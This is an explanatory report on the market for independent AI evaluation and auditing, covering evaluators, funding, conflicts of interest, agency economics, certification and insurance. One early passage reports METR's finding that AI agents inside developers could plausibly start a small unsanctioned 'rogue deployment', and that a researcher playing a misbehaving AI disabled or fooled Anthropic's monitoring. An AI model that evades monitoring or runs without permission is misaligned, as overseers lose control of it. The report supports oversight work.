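# Market structure and the demand for independent AI auditing and evaluation

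## What independent AI evaluation is and who pays for it now

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems, and the checking of the companies that build them, by outside organisations. Most of the interest in it concerns the most capable general-purpose systems, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers train and release. These developers have large testing teams of their own, so they may not want to pay someone else to do the work. Founders or a few big investors control or largely own the companies, and they may also have less need for outside evaluation, because an owner with a seat on the board can question managers directly. Customers and the general public bear part of the risk but can neither run such tests nor question the managers.

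### Testing and auditing

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Some evaluations measure what the system can do in areas such as hacking or biology. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned, and some assess a company's safety procedures. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before they decide whether to release a model.

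The work of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent non-profit, shows the range of independent evaluation. METR is known for measuring how long a task an AI system can finish on its own. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports METR's estimate that this length doubled about every seven months over six years. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a more ambitious project, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from a company that looked for it. As part of the project, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks, acting in place of a misbehaving AI,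 and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's own notes, they would have caught the researcher almost at once. In embedded evaluation such as this, outsiders work within a developer and have access to its internal systems, staff and documents.

An auditor checks a developer's practices against a claim or a stated standard and reports a conclusion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification from evaluation. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit of a leading developer needs both, along with information that the developer does not publish. They propose four levels of assurance. The auditor relies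 more on what the company provides at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. They judge the upper two levels infeasible for now. They write that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level.

Buck, of the non-profit Redwood Research, prefers to distinguish between generating facts and analysing evidence. A test for dangerous capabilities generates facts, while METR's review of the sabotage report analysed evidence. He suspects that outsiders will need to generate only a small part of the facts that matter, with the company reporting the rest. He also doubts that the same organisation should do both jobs, because the skills seem so different. If he is right, these are two markets, and demand in one may not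 lead to demand in the other.

### Who checks, and on whose behalf

Every large developer checks its own systems. It has the best access and often the best engineers, but it also wants to release its products, and Brundage and colleagues point to the pressure this puts on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. A party with a stake in the developer, such as an investor about to commit money, a bank that wants to build on a model or an insurer setting a premium, may also check and has good reason to be thorough. Economists call this private information production, in which a large owner, lender or customer finds out for itself what it would otherwise learn from a public audit. But such a party looks for what matters to its own position and has no duty to share what it finds. An independent third party has no stake in the developer and can, at least in principle, report to people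 without inside access.

One reason to want a third-party auditor is the agency problem, in which managers know more about a company than its owners do and may act against the owners' interests. An auditor narrows this gap in knowledge. Another reason is external harm, which falls on people other than the company and its owners, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a criminal carries out with an AI model. Managers and owners leave this harm out of their private calculations because they don't bear it. If an owner also runs the company, there is little need for an auditor to watch the managers, but the risk to outsiders is just as large.

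Third-party evaluators can have conflicts of interest, meaning that they stand to gain from one verdict over another. The most obvious case is an evaluator that hopes to win its next contract from the company it is evaluating. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes less visible conflicts. An assessor who used to work for a developer may still hold its shares, which staff often cannot sell for some years, and an assessor may hope to work for the developer soon.

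Independence requires more than being outside the company. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies computers and other resources. They must also be able to run and repeat tests in practice, and have the means to continue over time. An organisation can be free from undue influence but lack the means to continue, for example if it publishes freely but runs its tests on computing credits that a company may withdraw. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls for as long as the grant lasts, and a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control.

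### Buyers and sellers

Independent AI evaluation has few buyers. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessment. LMArena (2026), a company that measures models by user preferences, works with OpenAI, Google and xAI. The two lists include six developers in total. "Buyer" is an imprecise term for them because they often provide model access and free computing rather than money.

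The largest recent arrangements followed the public pledges of September 2026. Anthropic engaged Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to work inside the company. OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is serious work, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

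MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini model by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The test ran inside a secure computing enclave with encrypted questions, so Google never saw the questions and AVERI never saw the model's inner workings. AVERI carried out the test independently and alone graded the answers, but it gave its report only to Google, in confidence, and nobody published a safety score.

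NPR cites an estimate that a few dozen organisations worldwide provide independent AI evaluation. As recently as March 2024, METR was the only safety-testing organisation to have partnered with leading developers, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Small specialist groups, most of them non-profits, do much of the work on severe risks. They include METR, Apollo, Transluce and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. The commercial firms are more varied, ranging from Accenture, a global consultancy, to Vals AI, a start-up that builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks.

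Governments also supply evaluations, but they do not charge developers for them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then addressed. Other countries have institutes too, but their resources vary widely. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published joint tests of an international network of ten such bodies and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model itself.

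### Who pays

Under the developer-pays model, the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for its work. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic has defended this arrangement on grounds of urgency, while saying that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release mentioned the potential conflict.

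LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and by December its annualized sales exceeded $30 million. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Its customers are buying information on what users like, which helps them improve and sell their models. Its sales are therefore good evidence of commercial demand for evaluation, but weak evidence of demand for evaluators who look for dangers that customers might not want made public.

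Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its first large grant came in October 2024, when the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative, raised about $38 million for a joint venture between METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. It does accept large amounts of free computing from developers in the form of tokens, the units they use to meter model use. METR has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. By Adan and colleagues' reckoning, METR therefore controls its budget but not all of the resources its tests depend on.

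Dependence on donors is a milder problem, but still a real one. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million to the non-profit research group from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million from the same funder in April 2025. If one foundation changed its mind, a good deal of evaluation work could lose its funding.

Public money pays for the government institutes and reaches private evaluators in smaller amounts. The UK institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office.

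### The size of the evaluators

In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million. CNBC presents the two figures together, and the growth is plainly large, but they are not quite comparable because commitments may be paid over several years. The Audacious grant alone was larger than METR's total recorded contributions for 2024, presumably because METR did not book all of it that year.

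METR's staff has grown more slowly than its funds. It had 20 employees in March 2024 and fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. The AI companies whose models they evaluate have thousands of employees. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* noted early in 2026 that OpenAI had raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion, roughly 1,500 times what METR's donors promised in its best half-year.

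More donations would not close the gap quickly. METR was optimistic about hiring in its June progress report, but by September its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to find enough researchers despite the new money. Developers compete for the same people. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim writes that median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics is between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. The comparison is with academics, but higher pay probably has a similar pull on safety testers, and a job at a developer also brings access that no outsider has.

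The imbalance shows in how much access evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers describe sharing a single connection to a model and soon reaching its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says such conditions arise because developers grant access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." Evaluators with enough donations to refuse developers' money still face this pressure, because developers can deny them access.

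There are four competing views on what should happen next. The first is that developers and their main owners can do the checking themselves, because they have the expertise and their own money is at stake. The second is that customers, insurers and investors will demand audits even if the law does not require them. The third is that governments should require audits and license private firms, known as independent verification organisations, to carry them out. The fourth is that public bodies should do the work, or that evaluators should be paid from a pooled fund that companies contribute to but do not control. These views differ on whether concentrated ownership reduces the demand for auditors, whether in-house expertise replaces outside evaluation, whether it matters who chooses and pays the evaluator, and who receives and uses the findings.

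## The case that developers and their main owners can check for themselves

People who think developers can check themselves make two arguments. The first is that companies hire auditors largely to reassure investors who cannot inspect the company themselves, and the main investors in a leading AI developer often can. The second is that the engineers who built a system know it better than outsiders do, and can test it sooner and without disclosing secrets. Neither argument requires developers to be unusually virtuous, because a company that could lose billions of dollars in an accident has a selfish reason to look for the fault beforehand.

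### Why managers agree to audits

Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gives the standard account of why companies pay for audits. It describes the agency problem as one between a principal (here the shareholders) and an agent (the managers) who makes some decisions on the principal's behalf. It defines agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour ("bonding"), and the loss that remains despite both.

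Suppose a founder runs a company and owns all of it. Each dollar of company money she spends on her own comfort costs her a dollar. After she sells 40% of the shares, each dollar costs her only 60 cents, so she will probably spend more. Buyers can anticipate this and offer less for the shares, so the founder pays for her expected extra spending through the lower price.

That gives the founder a reason to accept limits. If she can convince buyers that she will behave, they will pay more, and she keeps the gain minus the cost of convincing them. One method Jensen and Meckling list is a contractual promise to have a public accountant audit the books. In their model, the founder bears the cost of the audit whether she or the shareholders pay the accountant. All of this depends on a competitive market in which buyers, on average, accurately estimate how much good the monitoring will do.

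If the theory is right, companies should buy audits even when no law requires it. Watts and Zimmerman (1983), in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, looked for historical evidence of this, from medieval English merchant guilds to the creation of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021), in *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, measured the American part of this history using the annual reports of 1,528 companies. Fewer than 30% of public companies hired auditors in 1900. By 1933, just before the SEC made audits compulsory, about 80% did, and the researchers estimate that the new rule raised that share by at most eight percentage points.

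This is good evidence that investors' money can create demand for audits, though there was some compulsion, since the New York Stock Exchange had been asking companies that listed their shares to commit to annual audits since April 1932. The older history is weaker support. *Agency, Auditing and the Unregulated Environment* (Mills, 1990) concluded that the pre-modern evidence does not establish that audits would exist if the law only enforced contracts.

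For AI developers, this argument supports the opposite conclusion. If managers accept audits to get a better price from distant shareholders, they have less reason to do so when the shareholders are few, close and expert. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations separate monitoring decisions from making them when the decision-makers do not bear the financial risk. A founder who makes the decisions and also bears much of the risk has less need for that separation. The American data provide slight evidence for this too. Bourveau and colleagues found that the companies that never took up audits were larger and more profitable than the rest, were more likely to pay dividends, and had shares that were harder to trade. They interpreted this as a sign that audited companies were catering to investors who trade. Investors who hold shares only briefly have little time to get to know the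 managers.

### Owners who can look for themselves

Concentrated ownership may also substitute for an auditor. *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1986) starts with companies that have many small owners. It may not be worthwhile for any one of them to monitor the managers, because that owner would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone else. A large shareholder partly solves this free-rider problem.

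In their survey of later work, Edmans and Holderness (2017), in *Blockholders*, express the idea as a simple rule. Let α be the fraction of the company that an owner holds, c the cost of monitoring, and Δ the amount that monitoring would add to the company's value. The owner monitors if

c ≤ α × Δ

If monitoring costs $5 million and would add $100 million to the company's value, an owner with 1% would gain only $1 million and wouldn't pay for it. An owner with 10% would gain $10 million and would pay, and the other shareholders would get the remaining $90 million of benefit for free. If four investors held 2.5% each in place of the one with 10%, none would gain enough to pay for monitoring alone. Monitoring therefore depends on the size of the largest stakes, and a developer with few investors could still lack a good monitor.

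How easily an owner can sell its shares also affects its incentive to monitor. An investor who discovers a problem may prefer to sell quietly to someone who hasn't noticed it. Edmans and Holderness show that this temptation reduces monitoring, although they regard it as only one factor. Shares in private companies often come with restrictions on sale, such as a right of first refusal for the other shareholders. A large investor in a private developer may therefore have to fix a problem because it can't easily sell its shares.

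Lenders face the same problem as shareholders. In *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, Diamond (1996) illustrates his 1984 theory with a business that needs to borrow $1 million and could raise it from 10,000 people who lend $100 each. It would cost each lender $200 to find out how the business is really doing. Together they would spend $2 million to monitor a $1 million loan, so none of them does it. Their only protection is then a threat to shut the business down if it fails to pay. The business does badly one time in five, and shutting it down then destroys an asset worth $1 million, an expected loss of $200,000. A bank that makes the whole loan can monitor it for $200 and avoid most of that loss.

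A lead investor could play the bank's role for an AI developer. Its staff would question the engineers and read the internal test results before it invested, and smaller investors would be reassured by the size of its investment. Private information production works best in cases like this, where one well-informed party does the work once, has a lot to lose by doing it badly, and needs no published report.

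But Diamond points out that the monitor's findings do not become public, and that outsiders cannot even confirm that it did any monitoring. The bank's depositors can accept this because the bank has promised them a fixed repayment and suffers if it breaks the promise, and because its many different loans are unlikely to all fail at once. A developer's investors have made no such promise to the people an AI accident might hurt.

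The large-shareholder theory has a similar gap. In the simplest version that Edmans and Holderness present, the best outcome is for one owner to hold the entire company, because that version counts only the company's value and the cost of monitoring and leaves out harm to strangers.

### Making the check or buying it

The argument from skill concerns what economists call the make-or-buy decision. Jensen and Meckling trace it to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that a company does a job internally when that costs less than buying it in the market. Buying an AI evaluation involves much more than paying the evaluator's fee, because the developer also has to negotiate access, explain its systems to newcomers and guard against leaks.

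An internal audit team checks a company's controls and reports directly to the board, which keeps it separate from the people who build and sell the product. A developer can staff the team with employees, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or put an employee in charge and bring in specialists as needed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares these options in detail.

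Employees have some advantages over outside auditors. They learn how safety procedures work from day to day, rather than how the documents describe them, and they are still there six months later to see whether anyone fixed a problem. They also work inside the company's existing security. An outside firm needs sensitive material to do the job properly, and Gomez and colleagues think that sharing it that widely may not be feasible for a developer whose models could do extreme damage in the wrong hands. If the developer withholds the material, the audit is less useful.

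Speed is another reason to use employees. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers produce a major new model roughly every 110 days. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly as the model changes and users find new ways around its safeguards. A manager can move an internal team to a new problem the same day, whereas an outside firm may need a new contract first.

Some companies have brought audit work in-house as they matured. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a mixed team, and did most of the work itself by 2024. This is only one example, and regulators still examine a bank from outside no matter how it handles internal audit.

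Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement. They warn that outsiders may see a purely internal team as "marking one's own homework", and that engineers who move into audit may end up checking controls they helped to design. Jensen and Meckling reached a similar conclusion from theory. Managers already collect much of the information that investors want, so it is cheaper for the company to produce the reports than for investors to do so, but in the same passage they have an independent outside auditor testify that the reports are accurate. The saving comes from letting the company gather the facts, as Buck also expects for AI, so it doesn't justify letting the company vouch for them.

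### Self-assessment as public policy

Companies have put this case to governments. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on how to hold AI companies to account and published its conclusions in March 2024. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records that the Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, wanted the government to let industry assess itself. The Developers Alliance wanted accountability measures to be voluntary. TechNet, which represents technology companies, thought compulsory independent audits were premature. BSA, a software industry group, would accept a legal duty to carry out impact assessments if companies could do them internally. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough on some issues, including testing before release.

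Even then, not everyone in the industry agreed. Anthropic was among those who recommended mandatory "red-teaming" for the general-purpose models that other products rely on. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Opponents of compulsory audits pointed to their cost, especially for small businesses, and to the lack of agreed standards. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which could hurt a start-up but is trivial for a company valued at hundreds of billions. The lack of standards is a better objection, because an auditor needs something to audit against. NTIA acknowledged both points but still supported requiring independent evaluation where the risk warranted it, as a check on false claims and dangerous systems. It thought governments could keep costs down, for example by setting up a board to develop shared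 audit standards.

The policy writer Dean Ball (2026) makes a more recent argument for trusting developers, based on doubts about government. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* discusses how officials should respond to AI systems that help to build their successors. Ball opposes safety and security standards for the leading developers at present, because he doubts that policymakers could design good ones and thinks a bad attempt would probably make practices worse. He also expects more advanced AI to change both what standards could achieve and what people would want from them. He therefore considers trusting the developers "the best option on the table".

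Ball adds that the trust should not be blind. If the law required Walmart to publish its income but nobody audited companies, he argues, Walmart could comply by publishing a number, and investors would have no way to know whether it was true. He thinks AI is in much the same position. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but neither law, he writes, provides a way to verify that developers do what they document. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex early in 2026, a campaign group called The Midas Project accused it within a day of breaking the California law. No trusted body existed to settle the matter, so people argued about it online.

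Ball proposes that private experts check whether developers live up to their own public claims. He is an unpaid adviser to AVERI and holds a small stake in a start-up that works on AI insurance, so he has some interest in a market for verification. If anything, that makes his willingness to leave the standards to developers more persuasive. His position also shows that the first view contains two separable claims, since one can believe that developers are best placed to decide what counts as safe practice and still want someone else to confirm that they follow it.

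### A worked example

None of the theories above covers external harm, but an example with made-up numbers shows how much it can matter. Suppose an accident would cost a developer $10 billion and other people $90 billion. An outside audit costs $8 million and reduces the probability of the accident by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth $10 million to the developer (0.1% of $10 billion) and $100 million to everyone, including the developer. An internal team costs $5 million and reduces the probability by four-fifths as much.

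| Option | Cost | Reduction in probability | Benefit to the company | Benefit to everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | $5 million | 0.08 points | $8 million | $80 million |
| Outside audit | $8 million | 0.10 points | $10 million | $100 million |
| Adding the audit to the team | $8 million more | 0.02 points more | $2 million more | $20 million more |

The company chooses the team because the team leaves it $3 million better off after costs, while the audit would leave it only $2 million better off. Once it has the team, the company has no reason to buy the audit as well, because the audit would cost $8 million and add only $2 million of benefit for the company. For society as a whole, the audit would add $20 million of benefit, which makes it well worth the cost.

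In this example, the managers served the owners faithfully and the team did its job. Different owners would not have changed the result. A founder who held every share would make the same calculation as ten thousand small shareholders with a perfectly loyal manager, because none of them would bear $90 billion of the $100 billion loss. The company would pay for the audit as well as its own team only if it expected to bear at least $40 billion of the loss, since 0.02% of $40 billion is $8 million.

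The example assumes that the audit would find everything the team finds, plus a little more. If outsiders notice different problems, the audit is worth more to the company itself. Suppose the audit would have removed only a quarter of the risk that the team removes. Adding the audit then cuts the probability by a further 0.08 points, which is worth $8 million to the company and just covers the fee. With any less overlap, a selfish company would buy both the team and the audit. One reason to expect different findings, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that developers have a limited ability to foresee the risks their systems pose to the outside world. Outsiders have made such findings at least once, when METR's work inside Anthropic in March 2026 turned up several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

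The example also assumes that insiders report what they find and that managers act on it. Suppose that, with a release date approaching, half of the team's findings never reach anyone who can act on them. The team would then reduce the probability by only 0.04 points, worth $4 million to the company, which is less than the team costs. The owners would do better to replace the team with the audit, but they would first have to know that findings were going unreported, and the people best placed to tell them are the ones not reporting. Jensen and Meckling observed that agency problems exist at every level of management, so an owner who trusts the chief executive completely may still hear nothing from a tester three levels down.

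## The case that customers, insurers and investors will demand audits

A developer's own tests may satisfy its managers that a model is safe, but they are less convincing to a bank that wants to build on the model, an insurer that covers the bank, or a pension fund that might buy the developer's shares. These outsiders have no staff inside the developer and know that it wants to sell. Some people expect them to insist on independent audits, and expect developers to agree because an audited company will find it easier to get customers, insurance and capital. If they are right, governments could leave much of the job of getting developers audited to the market.

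### Why silence can count against a seller

Suppose many sellers each know the quality of their own product, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Buyers can't see the quality, so they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Any seller can have an honest inspector confirm the quality at no cost. If nobody does, buyers pay the average, 50. A seller with a quality of 90 would gain 40 by calling the inspector, and every other seller above 50 would gain something too. Once they all do, buyers know that any uninspected seller must be below 50 and offer only 25. Sellers between 25 and 50 then call the inspector, the offer falls to 12.5, and this continues until only the very worst remain uninspected.

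In the AI market, the developer with the best safeguards would invite auditors in first, and its rivals would have to follow or let customers assume the worst. Economists call this unravelling, and it doesn't require anyone to order sellers to disclose anything. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) credits the idea to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981.

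The argument weakens if verification is expensive. Let c be its cost and t the quality below which sellers stay silent. Buyers offer silent sellers the average of that group, t/2. A seller exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

If c is 10, every seller below 20 stays silent, and if c is 50 or more, nobody calls the inspector. For an AI developer, c is much more than the auditor's fee, because it includes staff time, the risk of leaks and perhaps a delayed release.

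Unravelling also depends on buyers noticing which sellers are silent. Suppose inspection is free again, but half the buyers infer nothing from silence and still value a silent seller at 50. If the price settles halfway between what the two groups would pay, about a third of sellers stay silent. People who use a free chatbot are probably among the buyers who infer nothing from silence.

Even attentive buyers can't assume the worst about a silent seller if the silence could have an innocent explanation. In a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, which Asseyer and Weksler build on, only some sellers have evidence of their quality, so a silent seller may be hiding a bad result or may have no result to show. Both explanations are plausible for AI. Researchers told NPR that evaluations often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was "very difficult"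 to make sure that results mean much outside the settings tested. So a developer could honestly say that no auditor can yet prove its model safe.

### What the certifier chooses to reveal

Even if every seller pays for a certificate, buyers might learn very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under some conditions, a monopoly certifier that chooses what to publish does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard. In the example above, a sole inspector could offer a certificate to any seller with a quality of 0 or more. If buyers think a seller without a certificate is worth 0, every seller needs one. Because all sellers are then certified, buyers value each at the average, 50, and the inspector can charge each seller almost 50. The inspector keeps nearly all the gains, and buyers learn nothing new.

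This is an extreme case. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that the result changes when sellers can choose their products' quality, because they then have no reason to improve it unless some information about quality is revealed. Milder versions are common, though. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, which awards pass/fail labels and typically keeps the exact test results confidential. Similarly, the voluntary US "Energy Star" label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory "EnergyGuide" label gives its exact energy use.

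Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal all the information they have about quality. AI evaluation is not a monopoly, but few organisations can test for the most severe risks. Competition may also make certifiers more lenient if sellers choose who certifies them, which is the usual complaint about credit ratings.

In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a regulator seeking the most transparency would choose a less precise test than one might expect, because more sellers would take it and buyers could then infer more from a seller's refusal. A modest audit that every developer accepts might therefore inform the market better than a demanding one that most refuse.

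*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) finds that buyers learn more when sellers pay for certification than when buyers pay for it themselves, contrary to what critics of the developer-pays model might expect. A seller's decision to pay is a signal, so buyers learn about the sellers who don't pay as well as those who do. Certification bought by buyers works as an inspection, and the certifier will sell more inspections if the market stays opaque. For example, someone who hires a mechanic to inspect a used car has no reason to share the findings with the next customer, and the mechanic would lose business if every car came with a public report. The paper concludes that certification paid for by sellers is preferable whenever transparency benefits society.

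This is a good argument for letting developers pay for evaluations, provided that payment doesn't influence the verdict. But it doesn't support letting them choose the evaluator or decide what the evaluator may publish.

How much a certificate is worth also depends on the market. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) measured how much eBay's "top rated seller" badge raised demand on its British site. The badge helped most in crowded product categories, in categories where few other sellers had one, and for sellers with short track records. The most capable AI models come from a few famous companies, such as Google. If the eBay pattern holds for AI, these companies have less to gain from an audit than a little-known start-up does. However, choosing an AI supplier for a bank is very different from shopping on eBay, and a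 company known for clever products may not be known for safety.

### Business customers

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and later founded AVERI, thinks market pressure could lead to audits without a government mandate. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he expects large companies might refuse to run critical processes on an unaudited model.

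Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, offer a formula for what such a company stands to gain. They write the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

where E(X) is the average return the company expects, σ(X) measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how strongly the company dislikes uncertainty. Take a bank that expects to earn $10 million from an AI system, with a σ of $6 million and a λ of 0.5. The system is worth $7 million to the bank. If an audit reduced σ to $4 million, the system would be worth $8 million, so the bank should be willing to pay up to $1 million for the audit. A hundred such banks would together value it at $100 million, although each would rather that another bank paid. Tomei and colleagues point out that E(X) covers private returns and leaves out external harm unless someone adds it.

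Customers can also protect themselves without an audit. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities, or promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up sales. A customer may well prefer this to an auditor's report, since an indemnity from a rich company pays out when something goes wrong. The indemnity also gives the developer a reason to be careful, but gives outsiders no information about the model.

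So far, demand from customers is weak. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, concludes in *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* that demand across the whole market for independent checks on AI falls well short of their value. In *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, the coalition attributes this partly to a lack of clear regulatory expectations and limited awareness. Customers request monitoring after release less than any other service, though the coalition considers it essential.

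If customers are waiting for regulators to tell them what to check, their demand comes partly from regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly found that rules such as the European Union's AI Act had provided some of the incentive for checks on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* (2025). It also found that market incentives could not take over until organisations agreed on definitions and practices.

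Market structure also makes it harder for customers to demand audits, because a customer that insists on one needs an alternative supplier. If only three developers make models that are good enough and none of them offers a satisfactory audit, the customer has to buy without one or do without the technology.

### Insurers

Brundage expects insurers to be especially important. A business interruption insurer could require an independent evaluation before it covers a company that relies heavily on AI. An insurer that covers an AI developer directly could demand an audit. "Insurance moves fast," he told Fortune. One of AVERI's funders is the AI Underwriting Company, which would profit if he were right.

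Insurers may also care about harm that their customers ignore. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, uses fire insurance as an example. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, but its owner gets no reward for that and so spends too little on fire resistance. A company that insures most of the street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread. Likewise, an insurer that had to pay the victims of an AI accident would consider losses that the developer ignores.

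Several big insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. The insurer Mosaic said the technology seemed too much of a "black box". In January 2026 the industry introduced standard wording that insurers can use in companies' general liability policies to exclude any claim arising from generative AI.

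Companies that lose insurance cover may turn to specialists such as Armilla, which sells liability insurance to businesses that use AI and performance warranties to businesses that sell it. In *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, Armilla's Dawson and Wahl (2026) favour basing insurance decisions on how a company governs its AI and on the results of independent checks and evaluations. This could create work for evaluators, though much of it would involve a retailer's chatbot or a bank's software rather than a leading developer's unreleased models. The article is advocacy by a seller of AI insurance, so it is weak evidence that insurers already turn away applicants without an audit.

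CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives a reason to doubt that insurers will demand audits soon. Insurers can't see which models a policyholder runs, how it governs them, or whether the controls it describes exist. Cyber insurers had about 20 years to solve the same problem and never developed a way to verify what policyholders told them. Tomei and colleagues are more positive about cyber insurers, crediting them with charging companies less for good security and refusing to cover those without it. Both accounts can be true, because an insurer can base its prices on a questionnaire without checking the answers. That rewards companies for reporting good security and creates little demand for auditors.

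Relying on insurers is also circular, because they need reliable evaluations before they can price AI risk, while evaluators hope that insurers will create the demand for those evaluations. Partnership on AI concludes that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for this reason.

A developer also won't pay much for liability insurance unless it fears being sued. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* explains that under current US law, AI developers are generally liable only if they failed to take well-established precautions and the victims can prove that those precautions would have helped. There may be no well-established precautions against a new kind of accident, so a developer may expect to win in court and see little need for insurance.

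### Making insurance compulsory

Insurers have not created the demand for audits, but the law could. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that governments require liability insurance, as an alternative to schemes in which developers choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. The insurer would assess the developer or pay someone else to. It would lose its own capital if it judged the risk badly, whereas an evaluator that is too lenient loses at most some of its reputation.

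This works well for fairly frequent accidents, because a careless insurer soon has to pay claims, but less well for rare disasters. An insurer could undercharge for cover against a once-in-a-century catastrophe, win most of the business and report good profits for decades. Its managers would have little reason to pay for a thorough audit that might drive the customer to a rival.

Pricing is hard for the same reason. If an accident would cost other people $90 billion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $90 million a year. If the chance is 1%, it is $900 million. Insurers have no record of past catastrophes to show which figure is closer.

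Insurers also limit their risk by covering many customers who are unlikely to suffer losses together, much as Diamond's bank relied on many different loans. An insurer of leading AI developers would have perhaps half a dozen customers with similar products. Insuring the businesses that use AI may not spread the risk much either. Tomei and colleagues warn that many of these businesses share the same underlying models and that one failure could cascade across industries.

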